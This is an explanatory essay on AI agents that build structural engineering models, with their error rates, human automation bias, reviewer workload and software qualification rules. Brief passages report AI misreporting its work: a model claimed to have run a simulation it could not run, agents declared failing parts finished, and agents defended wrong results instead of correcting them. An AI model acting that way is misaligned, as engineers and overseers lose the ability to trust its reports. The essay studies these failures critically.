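An AI auditor could probably have found the contradiction in the Edinburgh matrix, where the note at the front gave 10 air changes per hour and the room entries gave 4. Wallace Whittle's engineers found it in 2015 and changed the note rather than the room entries. To know which figure was right, an auditor would have needed the ventilation guidance as well as the spreadsheet, and someone at the hospital to confirm which patients would be in those rooms.

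## How AI systems produce engineering calculations, and how often they are right

An AI agent that models a building turns a written brief into dimensions, dimensions into coordinates, and coordinates into commands for an analysis program. It makes hundreds of these transfers in a few minutes. In Edinburgh, a single copying error went unnoticed for years. During 2026, several research groups measured how often the agents' finished models are right.

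### From a written brief to a solver script

Geng and colleagues describe each step their agents take to model three-dimensional building frames. In their example, grid lines divide the building's plan into nine rectangles, and a table gives the number of storeys on each. One rectangle has no storeys, another has one, and the rest have two or three. Every floor slab carries 10 kilonewtons per square metre, and wind pushes on one side.

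One agent extracts these numbers from the text and arranges them in a fixed format. Another works out the plan of each floor, so that a two-storey rectangle appears on the first and second floors but not on the third. Three agents then list the nodes, girders and slabs of each floor, and another joins the floors with columns. Others add the supports and loads. The last two write a script, sometimes more than a thousand lines long, for the commercial finite element program SAP2000, which solves the equations. The agents take about three minutes and cost about 19 cents per building.

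Each agent is a language model with its own narrow instructions. GPT-OSS 120B does the spatial reasoning and Llama-3.3 70B writes the code. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download. On three test buildings, the full system was right in 80 to 90 percent of runs. Without the agent that works out the floor plans, it was right in 20 to 50 percent, and when one agent had to write the whole script, no run was correct.

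Between steps, ordinary code checks for duplicate nodes, girders missing an end point and columns that are not vertical. If it finds any, the agents repeat the step.

The language models leave the structural arithmetic to the solver. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps when agents estimate the probability that a beam, column or other component will fail, given uncertain loads and materials. On 20 problems, the median error was 3.8 percent when the agents wrote and ran code, compared with 76.6 percent when one of the same language models simply stated an answer. In one stated answer, the model introduced its figures with "Running this simulation yields", although it had no means of running anything.

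### Models that run but describe the wrong structure

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes "loud" errors from "silent" ones. A misspelled command is a loud error because it usually stops the import or the analysis, so somebody notices it. After a silent error, the run finishes and the results look plausible, but they don't mean what the user thinks.

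Most of the remaining errors in the building frames were of two kinds. Agents sometimes gave columns the properties of beams or left a section out. They also left out loads or added loads that were not in the brief. Both kinds of error arise after the last geometry check.

A hand calculation would catch some of these errors. In the example building, the slabs on all floors add up to 564 square metres, so the supports should carry 5,640 kilonewtons, ignoring the weight of the frame itself. If an agent forgets the load on one slab of 33 square metres, the total drops to 5,310, and an engineer who compares the two totals will see that some load is missing. The same check would not reveal a column given a beam's properties, because the supports would still carry the whole load. The beam section has less than half the column section's bending stiffness in the stronger direction, so the model would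 give the wrong sway and the wrong distribution of forces.

The same group's earlier work on flat frames, *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, gives an example from a version that ran on Llama alone. The storeys were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres high, so the floors should have been at 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15 metres, but the agent placed the top three at 13, 16 and 18. A solver can analyse an 18-metre frame as easily as a 15-metre one. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a related problem in other kinds of simulation, where an agent assigns a valid material to the wrong region.

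An unsuitable method can also give a wrong answer from correct data. For a bridge girder, the agents that Jeon and colleagues built chose a method that treats the boundary between safe and failed conditions as flat, but the girder's boundary was strongly curved. The code ran and gave a failure probability of 0.12 percent, when the true figure was about 2.3 percent, about 19 times as high.

In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 50 written requests for structural analysis, three times each. With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87.0 percent of the 1,350 runs, but most of these models were wrong. The model matched the structure in the request in only 25.0 percent of runs, and 22.0 percent of runs passed every check.

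An agent has to guess more when the brief is incomplete. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a group of agents a single photograph of a steel shelf bracket. In 22 minutes and for about a dollar, they produced a mesh of 171,504 nodes, ran seven analyses and wrote a report in which they concluded that the bracket was too weak. Wilke then measured the bracket. Its arms were 150 millimetres long and 3 millimetres thick, but the agents had used 125 and 2.5.

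These two errors partly cancel. The agents' own beam formula gives a bending stress of 480 newtons per square millimetre with their dimensions and 400 with the measured ones. The sag depends on the cube of the ratio of length to thickness. The agents' figures for both dimensions were one sixth too small, so the formula gives a sag of 7.5 millimetres either way, and comparing that figure with a measurement on the real bracket might not have exposed either mistake. The verdict also depended on a load of 200 newtons, the weight of about 20 kilograms, which the agents had inferred from the picture. The bracket would have been strong enough at a quarter of that load. Wilke concludes that a professional engineer must review and sign any such analysis.

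### Ninety percent, twenty times

The 90 percent figure for three-dimensional frames comes from tests on ten buildings. The buildings had up to seven storeys and plans of 9 to 24 rectangles, with setbacks, internal voids, and L-shaped, U-shaped and cross-shaped layouts. Geng and colleagues ran each brief ten times and compared the results with models they had built by hand. They counted a run as correct only if every response they monitored was within 1 percent of the hand-built model. For every building, at least 80 percent of the runs were correct.

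An office that relied on such a system would care about a whole batch of work. If each model has a 90 percent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that twenty models are all correct is

0.9^20 = 0.12,

or about 12 percent. On average two of the twenty would be wrong, and nothing in the output would say which.

This calculation is imprecise because it relies on only 100 runs. The true success rate could plausibly be between about 83 and 94 percent, which would put the chance of getting all twenty right between 2 and 29 percent. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. If the system always failed on the same kind of building, an office that never designed that kind might get all twenty right. Without assuming independence, an average success rate of 90 percent allows the chance of getting all twenty right to be anything from zero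 to 90 percent.

A wrong model can still lead to a safe design. An extra load usually makes a design heavier than it needs to be, and an engineer who looks at the model in SAP2000 may spot a bare slab. But ordinary briefs would probably produce more errors, because the test briefs were complete and unambiguous, and all ten buildings had the same loads and materials. The system also handles only rectangular grids and static loads, and it can't model shear walls, which resist wind and earthquakes in many real buildings.

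### Tests of newer and more general models

Geng and colleagues also gave the ten briefs to GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro, two leading general-purpose models, and asked each for a complete SAP2000 script. Neither produced a correct structural model. SAP2000 accepts a script only if its table names match exactly, and it could import 4 percent of the scripts from GPT-5.4 and 47 percent from Gemini. Some of the imported scripts left out girders or put a courtyard in the wrong place.

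The comparison was uneven because the specialised agents had a template of SAP2000 commands in their instructions and the general models had only the brief. The score of zero therefore largely measures how well the models remembered one program's file format. Qin and colleagues found that general models do much better with suitable tools. When their agents could choose specialised instructions for each type of structure, the success rate rose from 22.0 to 82.9 percent. GPT-5.5 reached 91.3 percent and the best model, GLM-5.2, reached 97.3 percent. The agents did worse when working from drawings, with an average success rate of 53.2 percent. They usually recognised the type of structure but often got its connections, supports or loads wrong.

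*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models simulate machines instead of buildings. The better of two proprietary models built correct simulations of rigid mechanisms, such as pendulums and simple vehicles, in 91.4 percent of cases. Machines with flexible parts, which need a finite element mesh, were considerably harder to simulate.

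*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) covers the most recent models. It tested them on writing finite element code, which is closer to making an analysis program than to using one. The 17 problems included metals that deform permanently and structures that vibrate. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each did so in 82.4 percent. These results strongly suggest that the models can handle the mathematics of finite elements, but they give little indication of how well the models would turn an architect's brief into a building frame.

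| Task | Tested by | Runs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat frames, specialised agents | *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture* | 99% |
| 3D frames, specialised agents | Geng and colleagues | 90% |
| 3D frames, general models given only the brief | Geng and colleagues | 0% |
| Written structural requests, specialised tools | Qin and colleagues | 82.9% on average, 97.3% for the best model |
| Structures from drawings | Qin and colleagues | 53.2% on average, 76.7% for the best model |
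| Rigid mechanisms | Gerstmayr and colleagues | 91.4% for the best model |
| Finite element code, one attempt | Hamdi and colleagues | 87.1% for the best model |

Hamdi and colleagues also let six models run their code, test it and revise it before submitting. This usually helped, but 249 finished submissions were still wrong. In most of these, the agent had tested too few cases or relied on checks that were too general. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested its solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver then failed on a distorted mesh. Similarly, the tests in the Sleipner case used regular elements, but the real mesh contained skewed ones. In 28.5 percent of the wrong submissions, the agent's test contained the same mistake or unproven assumption as its code, so the two agreed. Results improved when one model wrote the code and another tested it.

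Rodrigues (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, studied agents that design mechanical parts and counted how often they declared a part finished when it failed a check of its dimensions or features. Changing only the rules for declaring a part finished cut these silent failures from 14 in 156 to 5. Some of the agents' false confidence therefore comes from their instructions, which developers can change without waiting for a better model.

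### A floating wind foundation

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run a chain of conventional programs and design the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt wind turbine. Their paper, *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, reports that the design received Approval in Principle from the China Classification Society, which sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them.

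The language model first turns written requirements into a specification. An optimisation program then takes a published reference design, removing steel where stresses are low and adding it where they are high, and the finite element program CalculiX recalculates the stresses each time. The system then enlarges the layout for the bigger turbine. It starts by multiplying the horizontal dimensions by the square root of the ratio of the power outputs, so going from 5 to 20 megawatts would double them. Another optimiser adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes over 100 rounds, and the program Zwind simulates the platform in wind and waves.

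When a step in the loop fails because the mesh is faulty, a solver stops or a result exceeds a limit, the system picks a correction from a predefined set and repeats the step. For example, if a steel member carries 105 percent of its permitted load, the system sends the design back for new dimensions. The language model can propose any design, but it can't override the load limit.

Yu and colleagues compared the result with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration unit that more than 200 people had developed over two years. The new design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, which saves 8.1 percent, or 450 tonnes for the whole foundation. The estimated cost fell by the same percentage. The comparison may overstate the savings, because the new design is still a concept. Detailed design often adds steel for joints, access and fabrication, and the system does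 not yet produce welding plans or other construction documents.

The system can stop once a design passes a scoring module called the Automated Reviewer. The module gives each design marks out of 100 for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life, and combines them with fixed weights. To pass, a design needs at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each item. The chosen design scored 91.

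The team then sent its drawings and calculations to the classification society, whose experts asked three rounds of questions. They began with the reasons for the design and its stability in still water, then moved to strength and fatigue, and finished with the mooring lines and extreme weather. The team answered with further analyses and design changes. Once every question was settled, the society issued its approval, which confirms that the concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules at the concept level. A detailed design still needs its own approval.

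### What one approval can validate

Yu and colleagues go further, calling the certificate "gold-standard" proof that the Automated Reviewer predicts human reviewers' judgments. If they are right, the system could screen thousands of designs without human review.

The certificate is poor evidence for this. The team submitted only its highest-scoring design, so it is unknown whether the society would have rejected one that scored 60 or 70. One pass in one attempt is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 5 percent. The team also revised the design during the review, so the society did not approve exactly the design that the Automated Reviewer had scored.

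A passing score of 85 is an odd choice for predicting approval, because it is the 90th percentile among existing projects that had passed independent reviews. About nine in ten of those approved projects would have scored too low. Steel use and cost carry 55 percent of the weight and fatigue life only 15 percent. A design with the lowest permitted mark for fatigue would still pass if it averaged 90 on everything else. The score seems mainly to reward economical designs. The solver loop checks strength, stability and motion earlier, and the Automated Reviewer runs no simulations of its own.

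Some better evidence comes from 11 real floating wind projects, which the team scored both with the Automated Reviewer and against published classification rules. The scores differed by 3.9 points on average, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.717. But the team had calibrated the Automated Reviewer on the same projects, so this shows how well it fits known designs more than how well it would judge a new one. A proper test would give human reviewers a mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring designs without telling them the scores, and record their verdicts before anyone changed the designs.

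The approval supports a more modest but still impressive conclusion. A language model directing reliable solvers arrived at a concept that a classification society accepted. It did so with experts asking questions and a team able to answer them.

### Surrogate models

In an agent like this one, a solver still calculates the forces. A surrogate model predicts them instead, which is useful when one simulation takes hours and a designer wants to compare thousands of shapes. The designer can use the surrogate to find a few promising candidates and then run the full simulation on those.

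The danger lies in cases unlike the training data, and a steel column is enough to show why. Suppose the column has a cross-section of 5,000 square millimetres and its steel yields at 275 newtons per square millimetre. In idealised theory, a short column fails when the steel yields, at

5,000 × 275 = 1,375,000 newtons, or 1,375 kilonewtons.

A long steel column buckles sideways before it crushes. The buckling load is π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the steel, I measures the cross-section's resistance to bending and L is the length. If E is 210,000 newtons per square millimetre and I is 5 million millimetres to the fourth power, a 2.5-metre column buckles at 1,658 kilonewtons and a 5-metre column at 415 kilonewtons.

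Suppose a developer trains a surrogate on columns between 1 and 2.5 metres long. All of them yield before they buckle, so the right answer is always 1,375 kilonewtons. The surrogate will learn this perfectly, and it will also be right about any columns the developer holds back from the same range as a test. But for a 5-metre column it would probably still predict about 1,375, more than three times the real strength, because its training data contained no buckling.

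The developer has to test the surrogate on longer columns, or state the range it was trained on and have the program reject anything outside it. More data from the same range would not help, and neither would a high score on a test drawn from that range. Checking the range is simple for one input, but with twenty, a structure can be within the range of each and still combine them in a way that no training case did. Crater's table of limits had a similar weakness.

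### Comparison with conventional software

A conventional program normally gives the same answer each time it runs on the same input, but a language model often does not. In Qin and colleagues' tests with specialised tools, 82.9 percent of individual runs succeeded, but a model got the same request right all three times in only 67.3 percent of cases. Hamdi and colleagues similarly found that Claude Opus 5, used with one agent system, had a 96.5 percent chance of writing correct code at least once in three attempts but a 77.1 percent chance of doing so every time.

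Only the modelling varies, however. Once an agent has written a script, SAP2000 calculates the same forces from it every time, so a firm can keep the script and treat it like any other model. Human modelling varies too, but few firms would pay ten engineers to model the same building. Ten runs of the frame agents cost about two dollars, and an engineer can then check the places where the ten models differ.

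Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because the same misreading of the brief may affect them all. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, built a system that writes scripts for three analysis programs from one description. At least 90 percent of runs were correct for every frame. But the agents interpret the brief only once, so a load they missed at that stage would be missing from all three scripts, and the results could still match.

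Conventional software also has a clearer specification. A manual can state which equations a program solves, and a test can compare the result with beam theory, but no manual can list all the wordings that a language model will interpret correctly. Tests of different wordings have had encouraging results, but they were small. In one, three architecture students described frames in their own ways, and the flat-frame agents produced the correct analysis in all ten runs for each student.

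Agents have an advantage when information is missing because they can ask for it, whereas a beam program will accept an input such as "fully restrained" without checking it. Qin and colleagues included 50 requests with missing data, contradictions or other problems in their tests. In the cases that called for a question, the agents asked for clarification 95.8 percent of the time, but they completed the whole exchange correctly in 82.6 percent of runs.

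AI systems can also keep better records than most offices do. Yu and colleagues' system saved its logs, the input files for every solver and a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the contents. When the classification society questioned a result, the team could trace it to the step that produced it. In Edinburgh, such a log would have recorded who changed the note about ventilation, and when.

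Such a log shows what the agent did, not whether it was right. It would record that the agents set the load on the shelf bracket at 200 newtons, but not whether the shelf will ever carry more. An agent's own explanation is even less reliable. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended wrong results with sophisticated, consistent arguments and answered further questions with more justification instead of a correction.

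All these error rates come from tests and demonstrations, so they don't measure how often somebody builds from a wrong model. Investigators could attribute a collapse to an AI-made calculation only if they knew that AI had made it. An agent's script is an ordinary SAP2000 file, and after an engineer has imported and edited it, it may look just like a model made by hand. Unless the firm had kept the agent's records, investigators could trace the failure to a missing load without learning why it was left out.

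## Why engineers accept wrong results from computers

A wrong model does harm only if somebody accepts its results. Sometimes people accept them even when measurements on site contradict them.

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum, an arena in Connecticut, collapsed under snow at 4.19 am on 18 January 1978. About 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there the evening before, but the building was empty and nobody was hurt. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) traces the failure to design errors that a computer analysis had seemed to rule out. It also describes four occasions when someone reported that the roof was bending too much.

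### The bracing of the Hartford roof

The roof was a space frame, two horizontal grids of steel bars joined by diagonals, and measured about 91 by 110 metres. Its weight and the snow compressed the bars of the top grid. Each bar was 30 feet (9.14 metres) long, but the designers assumed that smaller members would brace it at its midpoint, leaving only 15 feet free to buckle. A designer makes the same kind of assumption when typing in the effective length of a floor beam.

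Around the edges of the roof, the members that met a bar's midpoint lay in the same sloping plane as the bar. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* explains that they could stop the bar from bowing within that plane but not out of it. The bar therefore had no bracing against out-of-plane bowing along its full 30 feet. Because the buckling load falls with the square of the unbraced length, a slender bar with twice the assumed unbraced length buckles at a quarter of the expected load.

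The computer model could not show this because it left out the smaller members. Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city, found that the model contained only the two grids and the main diagonals, with the roof's weight applied only at the main joints. The firm thought the designer would have detected the instability if the model had included the missing members and the loads on them. Nothing in the firm's findings suggests that the program solved its equations incorrectly.

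On the night of the collapse, the roof was carrying 3.2 to 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre, about half the 6.7 it should have been able to carry. A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, also blamed gross design errors but thought the bars had twisted rather than bowed. A consultant to the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard. The designers disputed the city's report, and the parties settled out of court, so no judge decided between these accounts.

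### Four warnings

The builders assembled the frame on the ground, where an inspection agency found that some of the joints had moved more than expected. According to ASCE (2020), the agency told the design engineers, but nobody took further action. Jacks then lifted the frame onto its four legs, and the measured deflection was twice the computed value. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

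Some difference is normal, but MacLeod and Weir could account for most of the gap between their two estimates of a truss's sag. At Hartford, the frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the estimated 18. An elastic structure sags in proportion to its load, so the extra weight would explain about 28 percent more sag. The frame sagged twice as much as predicted, and apparently nobody looked for the cause of the rest.

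Later a subcontractor could not fit the panels along the edge of the roof because the frame had bent so much. The project manager told the subcontractor to deal with the problem or be responsible for the delay, so it cut and remade the supports until the panels fitted. The year after the roof was finished, a member of the public worried about its sag, and the engineers and the contractor assured the city that it was safe. The city had not required its usual peer review, and the construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work.

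Martin and Delatte blame overconfidence in the computer analysis. That is plausible, but designers can defend a hand calculation just as stubbornly, and admitting a mistake once the frame was up would have been expensive. We can't tell from one case how much of the confidence was trust in the computer and how much was trust in one's own design. An experiment can separate the two better, because the researcher decides what advice people see and when it is wrong.

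### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the computer did not prompt them. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is no output to disagree with. The Hartford engineers' reply looks like an error of commission. The Sleipner A engineers made an error of omission when they hand-checked only the places their software had selected.

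The best controlled evidence comes from medicine. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial in which practising structural engineers review faulty calculations.

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage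 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 20).

Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large as the overall loss. But neither group worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the advice was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

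The other experiment measured errors of omission and did include unaided work. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images less often and more briefly.

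A much smaller aviation study found a similar result. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), one of eight pilots working without AI chose Hanover airport without considering the traffic there. When an AI system recommended Hanover, six of eight did the same.

These experiments show that professionals can be misled, but they probably exaggerate how often it happens, because the researchers planted far more errors than a system would make in actual use. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, clear automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases, and the AI improved performance overall. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers who had little reason to be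 careful.

The evidence closest to structural engineering comes from the inspection of components for hidden defects. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) gave participants an automated aid for evaluating inspection data. They accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct results, and both mistakes made their measurements of defect size less reliable.

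In *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions*, Rape (2026) asked 24 engineering students to look for errors in AI-written solutions to exam problems. They averaged 21.2 points out of 25 on these, and 19.1 on problems they had to solve themselves. But on the one fundamentally flawed solution, the kind a reviewer most needs to catch, students averaged 18, while classmates who solved the same problem from scratch averaged 21.3. This result comes from one question in a small pilot, and the two kinds of task were marked differently.

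### What strengthens or weakens the bias

Experience helps, but it did not fully protect the radiologists. Military training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for members of the public. But in a small user study of gear design, *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), an experienced designer simply took the AI's top suggestion. When the AI rated all the options equally, he became frustrated instead of using his own intuition.

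Being comfortable with technology does not make up for a lack of experience when checking a computer's results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with every answer marked right or wrong, and a score out of ten that was three points too low or too high. When teachers were told that a colleague had given the low score, their corrected scores still missed the fair one by 1.4 points on average. When they were told that an AI had given it, they missed by 22 percent more. The AI label made no clear difference when the score was too high. The label's effect was strongest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, and close to zero among science and mathematics teachers, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

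The teachers were therefore mostly deferring to the number in front of them, whoever had supplied it. This is a good reason for an engineer to write down a rough estimate before looking at the computer's answer, though there is little direct evidence that doing so helps. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) made participants answer before seeing the advice, because showing it immediately can increase over-reliance, but it did not compare this procedure with showing the advice first. The engineers at Hartford had a prediction to compare with the measurements, but it did not help because they had not decided beforehand how large a difference would make them stop.

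The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if correcting them took extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* found no increase in the frequency of automation bias under time pressure, but it had so few cases that it could have missed one. Time pressure may have made the resulting errors more severe.

Explaining an AI's answers has mixed effects on over-reliance. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists showed automation bias in 36 percent of the cases designed to mislead them, and in about 17 percent when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and online workers, written reasoning increased over-reliance and highlighting made no notable difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*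 (2026), richer displays led people to follow correct advice more often but did not help them reject wrong advice. A plausible reading is that an explanation helps when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the members bracing a bar, and that fluent prose mostly persuades the reviewer to accept the answer.

General warnings seem weak, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group, though, so it can't show that training is useless. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) proposes planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether staff notice. An engineering office could give reviewers a model with a missing load and count how many notice the omission, as long as the office removes the model before construction.

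### Ten times the output, the same reviewers

Suppose an office has two reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for checking, and produces 40 calculations a week. The time available for each is

60 / 40 = 1.5 hours.

If AI agents raise the output to 400 calculations, it becomes

60 / 400 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes.

A reviewer can compare the total load with the support forces in nine minutes, but can hardly determine in that time how every compressed member is braced. Reviewers who kept spending an hour and a half on each calculation would review only one in ten. The office would need 20 reviewers to check every calculation that thoroughly.

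Suppose also that one calculation in ten is wrong and that a full review finds three quarters of the wrong ones. Of the original 40 calculations, 4 are wrong and 1 gets through. Of the 400, 40 are wrong, and if a nine-minute review finds only a quarter of them, 30 get through. For only one wrong calculation a week to get through the same short review, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 300.

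If an agent designs ten versions of each roof, a reviewer needs to examine only the chosen one, so the extra output might be less of a burden. But the chosen version needs a more careful review than a single design would, because choosing the cheapest favours mistakes that make a structure look lighter. If each version has a 10 percent chance of missing a load, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten misses a load is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. That version may well look the cheapest.

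AI can also reduce the work of reviewing. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent and raised the detection rate from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers could then check for cancers that appeared between screenings, and found no increase. Engineering offices seldom get such feedback, because most structures never bear the full load they were designed for.

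In *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), a survey by the online calculator company Omni Calculator, 89 percent said they verified every AI result, but only 52 percent said they still did rough hand calculations to test the output. A promise to verify everything is hard to keep at nine minutes each, whatever the law requires of the person who signs.

### Losing the ability to check

A reviewer has to know roughly what the answer should be, which people usually learn by doing calculations themselves. In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) objects that discussion of AI in structural engineering has centred on automation and workflow, leaving the role of professional judgment in question.

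The most direct measurement of lost skill again comes from medicine. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before they started using AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study can't show whether the decline lasted.

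Engineers could lose skill in the same way, but the greater risk may be that new engineers never acquire it. One participant in the gear study said that with the AI's help "there wasn't much thinking" about which gear to find. A graduate who has only approved an agent's models may not know that a sag twice the predicted value is alarming. When Statoil needed a new base for Sleipner A, its contractor could return to slide-rule methods only because somebody still knew them.

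### When distrust does the damage

People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75 percent of trials, and participants would have matched that by always following it. Instead, they overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, which left them right in at most 64 percent.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so access to them brought no improvement on average. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76 percent with access to it and 74 percent without. An engineering example is the team that set aside a formula's warning about Columbia's leading edge. If an office made its engineers distrust all software,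 they would probably make more mistakes in hand calculations and explain away more warnings.

Disasters also give a biased picture of how engineers treat computer results, because wrong results that are caught seldom lead to an inquiry. The engineer who reported inadequate beams to CROSS and the building control officer who spotted a flaw in design software were both checking someone else's work and had no design of their own to defend.

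## Testing and approving software before engineers rely on it

A reviewer with nine minutes for each calculation cannot check everything in it. The office can hire more reviewers, or it can gather enough evidence about a program to stop checking some of its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described this choice in a paper on AI for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Before people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs approval based on evidence that should match the risk.

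The better option depends partly on how many calculations the office produces. Suppose gathering the evidence takes 600 hours and saves 1.5 hours of checking on each calculation. The office recovers that time after 400 calculations, which takes ten weeks if it produces 40 a week. But if the maker changes the program every month and the office has to start again each time, it spends 600 hours each month to save 240.

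### Tool qualification in aviation

Software that flies an aircraft must meet demanding standards, and so must many of the tools engineers use to write and test it. RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (DO-330, 2011) sets out the rules for these tools. Tool qualification means producing formal evidence that engineers may rely on a tool for a stated purpose without checking every output.

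A tool needs qualification if the team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and does not verify the output. The team can use an unqualified tool if it also does the step by hand. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the qualification evidence has to provide at least as much confidence as the step that the tool replaces.

The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could get wrong and how dangerous a failure of the flight software would be, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, sets out the combinations in a table like this one, where tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) is the most demanding.

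| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also skips other work because of its result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row fits the Sleipner A software that chose which locations engineers checked by hand. By aviation's reasoning, a program used this way needs more supporting evidence than one that only adds a check.

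DO-330 defines a tool as something that helps to make, test or change other software, so it does not directly cover a program that calculates the stress in a wing. However, it allows other fields to adopt its method, as LDRA points out. American rules let a manufacturer of large aircraft rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer has to run tests.

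### Design control and defect reporting in nuclear work

American nuclear rules focus more on checking the design than the software used to produce it. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations requires someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design. The verifier may review the design, redo the calculations by a different or simpler method, or run tests. They can work for the same company as the designer.

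Under NQA-1, the quality standard that many American nuclear firms follow, a firm must either verify a program in advance or verify its results in each application, the same choice that EASA offers. Advance verification also includes validation, which the piping subroutine SHOCK 2 would have failed. The firm must also state the limits within which the program gives correct solutions.

Part 21 of the NRC's regulations also covers defects discovered later. A company that supplies safety-related parts or services, including design work, must evaluate a possible defect and tell the NRC if it could create a substantial safety hazard. It must send the initial notice within two days of a responsible officer learning of the defect. One customer's discovery can therefore reach the others, whereas DO-330 covers the evidence a team gathers before it relies on a tool.

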